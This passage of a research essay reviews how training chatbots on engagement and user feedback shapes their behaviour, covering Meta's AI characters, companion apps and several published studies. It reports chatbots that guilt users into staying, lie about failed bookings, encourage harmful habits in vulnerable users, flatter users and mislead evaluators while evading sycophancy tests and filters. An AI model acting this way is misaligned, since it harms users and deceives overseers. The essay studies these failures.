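Meta can't train a model on engagement directly, because nobody can calculate how a small change to the model's internal numbers will alter people's use of it next week. Nie and colleagues therefore used reward models as stand-ins. After the public launch in July 2024, they released a new version roughly every three to six weeks, repeating the same cycle:

1. Staff sample recent chats with the current version. They filter them for safety and privacy, drop near-duplicates, and let no single character supply more than 3% of the conversations.
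2. Trained annotators compare alternative replies and choose the more engaging one. They also rewrite poor replies.
3. Engineers train a preference model on these choices. Smaller models learn to predict users' own reactions, such as whether they give a thumbs-up or write again within ten minutes.
4. Existing models draft several replies to each sampled chat. The highest-scoring reply becomes a training example if its score passes a threshold.
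5. Engineers fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B, one of Meta's open models, on these and other examples. They then apply reinforcement learning, using the preference model's scores as the reward.
6. Meta runs a seven-day A/B test of the most promising candidate against the current version.

Meta uses engagement data mainly at the last step, when it tests a finished model. The reward in reinforcement learning comes from annotators' opinions of what is engaging, so it is an approval signal.

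### What the live tests measured

Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which people used the characters. Engagement depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used them at all. Depth alone can mislead. Suppose four people use a character in a week. Two send 30 messages each and two send 10 each, so depth is 20. If the two lighter users quit after an update and the other two don't change their use, depth rises to 30 although nobody chats more. Breadth would fall, so it is useful to report both.

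The table gives the changes for the eight versions Meta released after launch. It also gives the reward model's win rate, which is how often that model scored the new version's reply higher than the old version's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
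| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but their detailed figures show that only six did. Version 8 had slightly lower breadth, though that change was within the margin of error.

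Some of these gains came from new features rather than training. Letting users ask for pictures in version 9 raised breadth by 1.7%, as much as the whole version did. Version 10 could send pictures unprompted. Nie and colleagues isolated the effect of training data by continuing one partly trained model's reinforcement learning twice, once on conversations from the latest version and once on conversations from older ones. The model trained on recent conversations had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the other.

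### Why version 12 failed

On user traffic, the reward model used in training preferred version 12's replies 70.7% of the time, the highest rate of any version. On internal traffic, from people testing the model for Meta, the rate was only 43.7%. In the live test, depth fell by 2.9%, just outside the margin of error of 2.7 points. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably.

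They then adopted a rule to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. They write that versions 13 to 15 kept to it, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done very well. The gap between the two win rates may be a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and under 6 for every other version. Any such rule is tentative, because there was only one clear failure to learn from.

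Meta caught this failure because it could check the reward model's scores against real engagement. Nie and colleagues report no similar check of engagement against what users want on reflection. Some of the gains probably came from better characters, since the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But engagement would also rise if the characters only became harder to leave, and, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, usage data can't distinguish the two.

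### Emoji and stock phrases

Meta treated some of its characters' habits as faults. The characters overused "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown", each at a rate of 3 to 4%, and used stock phrases to refuse requests. Engineers wrote a program that removed repetitive phrases from the fine-tuning examples and from the conversations used in reinforcement learning. Repetitive phrases in live chats then fell by 60%.

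Nie and colleagues also describe a surge of emoji in versions 11 and 12, which made replies seem formulaic. They say they brought it under control in later versions by changing the annotators' guidelines and the mix of training data. Their detailed figures fit this account poorly, because emoji appeared in 20.2% of replies from version 10 but only 15.9% from version 11 and 16.7% from version 12. The figures don't cover later versions. The surge may have appeared only in a different set of test conversations.

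To find out where the emoji came from, Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward them directly. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers explain that language models imitate the style of earlier messages in a conversation, and that training can amplify what they imitate. The reward model might also have favoured a bubbly tone that tends to come with emoji, which removing the symbols would not have prevented.

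If imitation is the main cause, a habit can pass from one version to the next, because each version learns from its predecessor's conversations. Using older conversations wouldn't solve this, and Meta had found that recent ones gave better engagement. Meta therefore cleaned the conversations before training on them. It also began tracking features such as length and emoji in the replies that annotators or reward models preferred, so that engineers could spot a habit before training strengthened it.

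### Why Meta did not use thumbs-up and continuation as direct rewards

Meta's users constantly supply reactions that cost nothing to collect. Predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation both agreed fairly well with the preference model. Even so, Nie and colleagues judged them unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because a chatbot could raise them without giving better replies. They found four biases:

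- Users often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows. A model trained on these ratings prefers wordy answers to useful questions.
- Users tend to rate at the end of a chat, when thanks, good wishes and flattery are common. The model learns to score flattery highly, which Nie and colleagues compare to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images. The model can therefore predict reactions by recognising the topic, without judging the reply.
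- A user's satisfaction with earlier messages colours the reaction to the latest one, so a reply can get credit for what came before it.

The bias at the end of chats can turn a harmless coincidence into a habit. Someone who has enjoyed a conversation may give a thumbs-up just as the chatbot says something nice in parting. The parting words did not cause the rating, but the two often appear together in the reward model's training data. Reinforcement learning could then lead the chatbot to use such words throughout the conversation.

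Meta still used these signals as extra scores when choosing replies for the fine-tuning examples. This puts less optimisation pressure on the model than reinforcement learning does, so the signals still had some influence on the finished characters, but a smaller one.

### What rewarding continuation does

Most of the biases Meta found concern ratings. Two studies from 2023 provide more evidence about what happens when engineers select replies that are likely to get another message from the user.

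In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot, and the users' responses to them. They trained a separate model to predict each of several signals, such as whether the user replied at all. For each signal, they then chose the draft that its model scored highest out of 20. GPT-3.5 labelled the results, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

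| Signal used to pick the reply | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 17% | 9% |
| Chatbot's own probability for the reply | 16% | 7% |
| User replies | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | 17% | 12.5% |
| User writes a joyful reply of at least 5 words | 8.5% | 6% |

The chatbot and the number of drafts were the same in the last four rows, so the choice of signal caused the differences between them. Pang and colleagues suggest that provocative messages can goad people into answering, much as an infuriating post draws comments on Facebook. Selecting for joy had the opposite effect, although they note that a chatbot tuned this way might steer people away from serious subjects. Independent raters would not necessarily have caught the problem, since they most liked the replies chosen to get 20 words or more, even though these were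 unfriendly more often than the original chatbot's.

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, tried a similar method on its customers. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe a reward model trained on past chats to predict whether a user would continue. Chai normally used the model's scores to choose among four drafts of each reply. In live tests, this lengthened conversations by up to 70%. Using eight drafts lengthened them by about a further 7%.

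Irvine and colleagues also compared three targets for the reward model over 30 days, measuring changes against the same chatbot without a reward model. One target used the app's retry button, which people press when they want a different reply.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
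| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The target that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on whether users returned a month later, so a team that measured only length would have chosen the worst target for retention. Avoiding replies that users disliked barely lengthened conversations but retained about twice as many additional users. The exact ratio is uncertain because the retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, and retention is itself only a measure of engagement. Irvine and colleagues showed that selecting for continuation made conversations longer, but they did not describe the selected replies, so it is unclear which habits caused the increase.

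### Chatbots that object to goodbyes

A chatbot tuned for longer conversations could learn to make it hard for users to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sent a farewell. The researchers did this 200 times per app and looked for replies that used guilt, pressure or a hook to delay the user's departure.

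Five of the apps gave such replies, to 37.4% of farewells on average. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, gave none. One typical reply was "You're leaving already?" Others implied that the chatbot would suffer, or described it grabbing the user by the arm.

The audit establishes that the behaviour recurs, but not why. De Freitas and colleagues say that it could come from optimisation, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning, and that they do not know whether designers are aware of it. Users may also contribute, since they write the characters on several of the apps and some may want a possessive one. Training data is another possible cause, as Chai's 2023 chatbot had been fine-tuned on novels, and lovers in fiction often beg each other to stay. Of the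 five companies, Chai is the only one whose training for continuation is described above, yet it had the lowest rate. That counts against a simple link between such training and clingy farewells, though Chai may have changed its methods by 2025 and the other companies may train for engagement too.

The effect of these replies on people is much clearer, because De Freitas and colleagues tested it in randomised experiments. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received a randomly chosen reply. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another, a separate group of 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

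| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The ratios are large partly because people who got a neutral reply left almost at once, and even the hook held people for only about a minute and a half. Curiosity explained the effect of the hook, and anger, not enjoyment, contributed to the number of messages people sent after the manipulative replies. In three quarters of 250 conversations that continued after such a reply, the person said again that they wanted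 to leave. Many people also answered out of politeness. In a third experiment, the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

A reward model trained to predict continuation would tend to score the hook highly, since it drew the most messages. Readers recognised the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but it did not make them more likely to want to quit, so the company would get little warning from customers. Begging and physical restraint did make readers more likely to want to quit, so a company that tracked lost customers might remove those tactics and keep the hook. Experiments with simulated users have tested whether training actually discovers such tactics.

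### Long relationships and their transcripts

A 15-minute conversation with someone else's chatbot reveals little about relationships that last for months. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, most of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. Some begged for love or started unwanted sexual exchanges, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker recruited on social media and approached people who had posted about their experiences, so these cases do not show how common the behaviour is.

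In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied much longer records: 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm in connection with chatbots and whose chats showed signs of delusional thinking. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, not a companion app. The researchers used a language model to label the messages, then estimated how much longer conversations lasted after each kind. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as after other messages, adjusting for how long they had already lasted.

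Romantic replies may have kept these people talking, but someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot will write more anyway and will also draw more romantic replies. Within three messages of a user's romantic message, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest. Moore and colleagues present the link between romantic replies and longer conversations as a correlation, and their participants came forward because something had gone wrong. The link could be much weaker among people who enjoy a romantic role-play and then close the app.

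Even a large and representative set of transcripts would not reveal what a company had trained for. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, analysed about 47,000 messages from conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika, and estimated the reward that would best explain how each chatbot responded to vulnerable users. They stress that this reward only describes the chatbot's behaviour, and that transcripts cannot recover the company's real training objective. For instance, when people talked to GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks, it gradually asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions. The chatbot had a memory of earlier sessions, so the change may have come from what users had already told it rather than from new training.

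Some of what keeps people in these apps comes from the interface rather than the model. *Playing Games with My Heart*, a 2026 evaluation of five companion apps, found many manipulative interface features and game-like elements around the chat. Designers added these, so retraining the chatbot would not remove them. To measure how much the training contributes, a company would have to vary only the reward, keep the interface, characters and instructions the same, and count the clingy replies. Companies already run live tests of this kind, but Meta and Chai published results about engagement and did not report how their chatbots behaved when users tried to leave.

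## Systems that gain by changing, deceiving or singling out users

The behaviours described so far mostly exploit people as they already are. A feed finds posts that a user will react to, and a companion chatbot finds a parting line that the user will answer. But when a system's reward depends on how users react later, it can also raise that reward by changing the users.

Suppose a man watches gardening videos, and each session earns the platform 5 points of engagement. Political rants bore him at first and earn 2 points a session. After three sessions of rants, he is angry enough about politics that they earn 9. Over T sessions, where T is at least 3, gardening earns 5T points and politics earns 3 × 2 + 9(T − 3) = 9T − 21. Gardening therefore earns more in total over five sessions or fewer, and politics earns more over six or more.

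A myopic recommender, which optimises one step at a time, would keep showing him gardening, because the first rant gets less engagement than another gardening video. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement over many sessions would show him the rants. Nobody has to program it to change his interests, since it only needs data in which people who saw rants early engaged more later. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, report rapidly growing interest in this kind of training, including notable work by YouTube and Meta.

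The change also makes it harder to tell whether the man rejects what happened. If researchers ask him afterwards, he may sincerely say that he wants political videos. Engagement data can't settle the matter either, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still score well as long as the user stayed engaged. A fairer test would compare his new tastes with those he would have had otherwise, which requires estimating both.

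### Estimating how a feed changes tastes

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true tastes they knew. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and everyone started near 130 degrees. At each of ten steps, the recommender offered a selection of items, the user tended to pick one that suited them, and their taste then moved towards what they expected the recommender to serve well. Users whose tastes lay in two regions of the circle chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

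The recommender trained to plan ahead moved users far from their starting point and concentrated them in one region. The short-sighted recommender did the same to a much smaller degree. Short-sighted training therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it, because people adapt to whatever a feed offers them.

A real platform can't look up tastes. It knows only what it offered and what people picked, so Carroll and colleagues estimated the shifts from those records:

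1. They trained a neural network to estimate a user's next taste from everything the user had been offered and had picked so far.
2. An assumed formula for how people choose turned this estimate into a prediction of the user's next pick. Training adjusted the network until its predictions matched the picks in the records.
3. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they let it offer a selection, used the network and the formula to simulate a pick, added this to the user's history and repeated the process. Averaging many such simulated futures gave the expected change in taste.

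The network's estimates were nearly as accurate as calculations using the simulation's true rules, and they remained fairly accurate when the assumed formula was somewhat wrong.

### A penalty on induced shifts

To judge a shift, Carroll and colleagues compared the user's new taste with the taste they began with and the "natural" taste they would have developed if the feed had offered items at random. They scored the user's picks by how engaging a person with each of the three tastes would have found them. In the gardening example, the man's new political videos would score badly because his former self would not have wanted them. The penalised recommender had to maximise the sum of all three scores.

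| Score of the items that users picked | Myopic | Planning ahead | Planning ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the user's current taste | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By the user's initial taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By the "natural" taste | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31% over the myopic recommender, but only by serving items that users would not have valued before. The penalty largely prevented this and reduced engagement by about 30%, to below the myopic recommender's level. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

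For these results, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders on the neural network's forecasts alone, which is closer to what a platform could do, and the penalty still worked. However, the forecasts overestimated the sum of the unpenalised recommender's three scores, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

The experiment shows that the incentive can exist and that a platform might be able to measure its effect. It does not show that real feeds behave this way, since Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a world in which a system gained by shifting users' tastes. Their penalty is also too cautious, because it would count against a feed that introduced someone to opera if they came to love it.

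### Training a chatbot on gameable feedback

A chatbot can win approval by misleading users, without changing their tastes. Feedback is gameable if a system can improve it by harmful means, such as deceiving the person who gives it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns from gameable feedback.

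The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users, played by language models that also rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot towards the first group and away from the second. They repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising. About 130,000 different opening situations kept the chatbot from memorising its replies.

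| Setting | Why the feedback was gameable | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Users wanted to continue a harmful habit and rewarded encouragement | To encourage violence, theft or drug use, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The booking tool failed, but users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to steer users away from booking |
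| Advice | Users were unsure about something risky, and those who tried it had a good time and gave higher ratings | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Users' questions revealed their opinions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan "clever" and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. In the booking setting, it sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. If the user gave up on the trip, the chatbot did not have to report that the tool had failed.

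Before training, the model almost always behaved well, with some lapses in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. Each conversation gave the chatbot only one or two turns, so unlike the recommender, it didn't need to plan far ahead. A false claim about a booking earns a good rating immediately, before the user discovers the truth. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and produced no significant further increase in harm.

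### How the chatbot singled out 2% of users

In these first experiments, every user gave gameable feedback. Williams and colleagues considered this least realistic for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth, so they repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. The chatbot received background notes describing some users as gullible or too dependent on it and others as independent. Only the vulnerable users rewarded harmful encouragement.

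Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sound advice. In an invented example, vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8, so the chatbot gets the highest ratings by treating the two groups differently.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating with 2% vulnerable users |
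|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 7.92 |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 8.02 |

If the chatbot couldn't tell users apart, encouragement would raise its average score only if more than 55% of them were vulnerable. Once it can tell them apart, encouraging the vulnerable users raises the average however rare they are. The overall gain is tiny, but the gain in a conversation with a vulnerable user is 5 points. This matters because the reinforcement learning formula that Shapira and colleagues use reweights the answers to each prompt separately, so sound advice to most users doesn't offset the reward for encouraging the few. In practice, rare cases take longer to learn, but Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect fading as the vulnerable share fell.

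The chatbot learned to target vulnerable users even when no notes described them as gullible. In one version, half the users were vulnerable, and the notes distinguished them only by hints about a favourite colour, such as a lucky red armband or a blue stress ball. The chatbot learned to encourage the people who liked red, and did so faster than it had with notes about gullibility. In another version, all users opened with the same messages, so only the rest of the conversation could reveal who was vulnerable. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. Removing sensitive details from a chatbot's memory would therefore not reliably stop it from targeting people.

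### Why average scores and standard tests missed it

In the invented example, targeting vulnerable users raises the average rating from 7.92 to 8.02, which would look like a modest improvement. Reading random conversations might also fail to reveal the targeting. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

Williams and colleagues ran two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a standard test for toxic language on their trained models. One sycophancy test adds a hint such as "I think the answer is…" to quiz questions, and the other asks for comments on a poem, argument or mathematical solution that the user says they like or dislike. Models trained only on vulnerable users often scored about the same as before training, and the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the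 original.

These tests contain quiz questions and poems, so they lack the cues that trigger the behaviour, such as a user with an addiction who trusts the chatbot too much. Although the scores didn't change, some of the bad habits spread to new settings, and a model trained only on the advice setting also consistently lied about bookings.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a safe check either. Williams and colleagues told a trained therapy model to write out its motives before it answered, and pressed it to keep explaining them. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In a conversation with a restaurant owner who was trying to stay off methamphetamine, it also wrote that the chatbot should validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". This may not have been the model's actual strategy, because a model's written reasoning does not always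 reflect what produced its answer.

### What the attempted remedies did

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety data to every round of training. Even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total, the therapy chatbot remained about as harmful. But it did better on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

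They also had GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of the filter: a simple question about harm, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, filtering could stop the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot then talked users out of booking. Williams and colleagues had let the judge see the failed tool calls and had told it that hiding errors from users was deceptive, yet it still let many such replies through. Users whom the chatbot had persuaded to stay at home might never suspect anything, whereas those given a false confirmation would find out at the airport.

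In the therapy and political settings, the filter failed for a different reason. The judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce harmful replies from the borderline ones that remained. Even when each conversation that passes a filter looks acceptable on its own, training can exaggerate a pattern across them.

### Simulated users and a small model

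No real person rated any of these replies, and Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their settings were unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took a harmful risk always had a good experience. They say they aimed to show what can emerge, not how often it does. They also argue that the 2% result makes the realism of the average user less important, because training could produce targeted harm even if only a small minority of real people reward it. Collecting real ratings over many rounds, they say, would have been very expensive and, with subjects such as drug use, possibly unethical.

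This is a good answer to the claim that such users don't exist, but we can infer little from it about how strong the effect would be in a real product. The simulated users rated every reply and did so consistently, whereas real users rate few replies, often for unrelated reasons.

Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on apps, such as Chai, that are known to optimise for user feedback. This fits their theory, but a few cases cannot show that the training caused the chatbots' behaviour.

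The researchers repeated the experiment with three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Problematic behaviour rose significantly in these too, although the researchers had tuned the training less. Commercial chatbots may be far larger and have had more safety training, so this result only reduces the concern about model size.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) also simulated a mixed population and found a smaller effect. When 10% of the simulated users were biased, training with Williams and colleagues' method raised the model's deception rate from 27.9% to 31.1%. The two results are hard to compare because the experiments used different tasks and measures, but this one suggests that a biased minority may not always produce behaviour as dramatic as in the therapy setting.

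### Do people approve convincing mistakes?

Williams and colleagues also relied on a study with human evaluators. They argued that paid raters should be harder to game than users, because the model usually has no information about who will rate it, so if training can teach a model to fool raters, it should also be able to teach it to fool users.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more if they judged correctly. For the story questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. The table compares the models before and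 after reinforcement learning.

| | Stories, specific reward model | Stories, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval by evaluators | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. After training, the story model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to write. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's clearer program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

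Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on these models.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the study's code. Carroll had also co-led the targeted-manipulation study and had cited the evidence now in question to support it. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), about a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were never given the story. The chatbot could therefore seldom learn to answer correctly, and the reward could only favour arguments that sounded convincing.

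Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original study had found no improvement. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations, the training with the specific reward model, or the programming experiment, in which the code had cut off about a third of the problems.

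Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators often can't check everything. This is partly right, because a customer who can't see a failed booking has no more access to the facts than a reward model that never saw the story. But a booking chatbot can see the error message and could report it, while the story model usually had no way to find the right answer. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that training rewards persuasion when neither the model nor its evaluator can establish the truth, but weak evidence that ordinary training with paid raters makes chatbots misleading.

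### Shoppers who learned the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about real people, because its chatbot had the facts. Liang and colleagues trained models to advise shoppers, using a table of product features that the shoppers could not see. A larger language model played the shoppers and gave the feedback. In one version of the training, this model judged the service straight after the conversation. In the other, which they call hindsight simulation, it first learned whether the product it had bought met its needs.

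As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose while the real benefit to shoppers fell. One model claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, although neither did. The model trained with hindsight said that none of the options had 8K resolution.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the service out of 5 before and after learning whether the product met their needs. Those who had bought it could then return it.

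| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that collected ratings straight after the chat would have found almost no difference between the chatbots, with a slight preference for the misleading one. The later ratings are also closer to the standard of informed reflection, because people gave them once they knew what the chatbot's advice had led to. However, the participants were not spending their own money, and the researchers told them what to look for and showed them replies the trained models had generated in advance.

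A standard test would again have revealed little. Training on immediate feedback raised the model's score on a general measure of sycophancy only from 0.685 to 0.700 (higher is worse).

### Training on real users' hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used feedback from real users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, who can react to a message with a heart. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it, together with rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter model. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

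| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant chat, as they do with the thumbs-up on Meta's AI characters, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version therefore began to say goodbye for no reason, and when a user typed gibberish it said it turn after turn. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on approval can therefore shorten conversations, whereas training on engagement would prolong them, as the clingy farewells of companion apps do.

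Unnecessary goodbyes annoy users without deceiving them, but other details are more worrying. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave proper refusals low scores because users seldom reward them. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to offset this bias. Hearts also increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be more vulnerable.

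Han and colleagues did not report whether the model treated vulnerable users differently. Real feedback might be too sparse for the model to learn to do this, since only about one message in a thousand received a heart. If 2% of users were vulnerable and they reacted as often as everyone else, about one message in 50,000 would get a heart from a vulnerable user. But on a service that sends 100 million messages a day, that would still be about 2,000 hearts a day.

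## Why the behaviour persists once learned

OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update of GPT-4o within days, after users publicly mocked it. Most habits attract less attention, and a company may lose users by removing one. Some habits also survive in later models after engineers remove the reward that caused them.

### Users return to the chatbot that agrees

In an experiment that Hall and Hart published in October 2026, 438 people each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the person's views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its default settings. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about the study, reports that people liked the validating chatbot and enjoyed the conversation more, and were keener to use it again. Those who used the challenging chatbot felt they had learned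 more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

A company that A/B tested the first two chatbots on return visits would probably keep the validating one. The result for the default model suggests that companies have already made such choices, though it doesn't show how. Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned after a single conversation, not whether they later made better decisions.

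Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the same attraction when people discussed real conflicts. On questions about personal matters, AI models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people who answered online. Participants who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, but they were also more eager to keep using the model. "The very feature that causes harm also drives engagement," the researchers write (quoted in WYSU, 2026). In an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which may explain why participants were less willing to make amends.

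Users could discourage flattery by rating it lower, but they often don't recognise it. According to PsyPost, participants in these experiments often described the flattering chatbots as fair and honest. They were even more likely to want to return if they thought the chatbot was objective.

The appeal of flattery did not wear off with repetition in a three-week study of 1,364 American adults, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). Some participants had no chatbot, while the others had 12 conversations about personal matters with a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. People with the sycophantic version felt more understood from the start, and the feeling grew slightly over the three weeks, although the chatbot remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. By the end, they were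 nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

In another of these studies, 500 people talked briefly with all three versions, without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance.

### What memory adds

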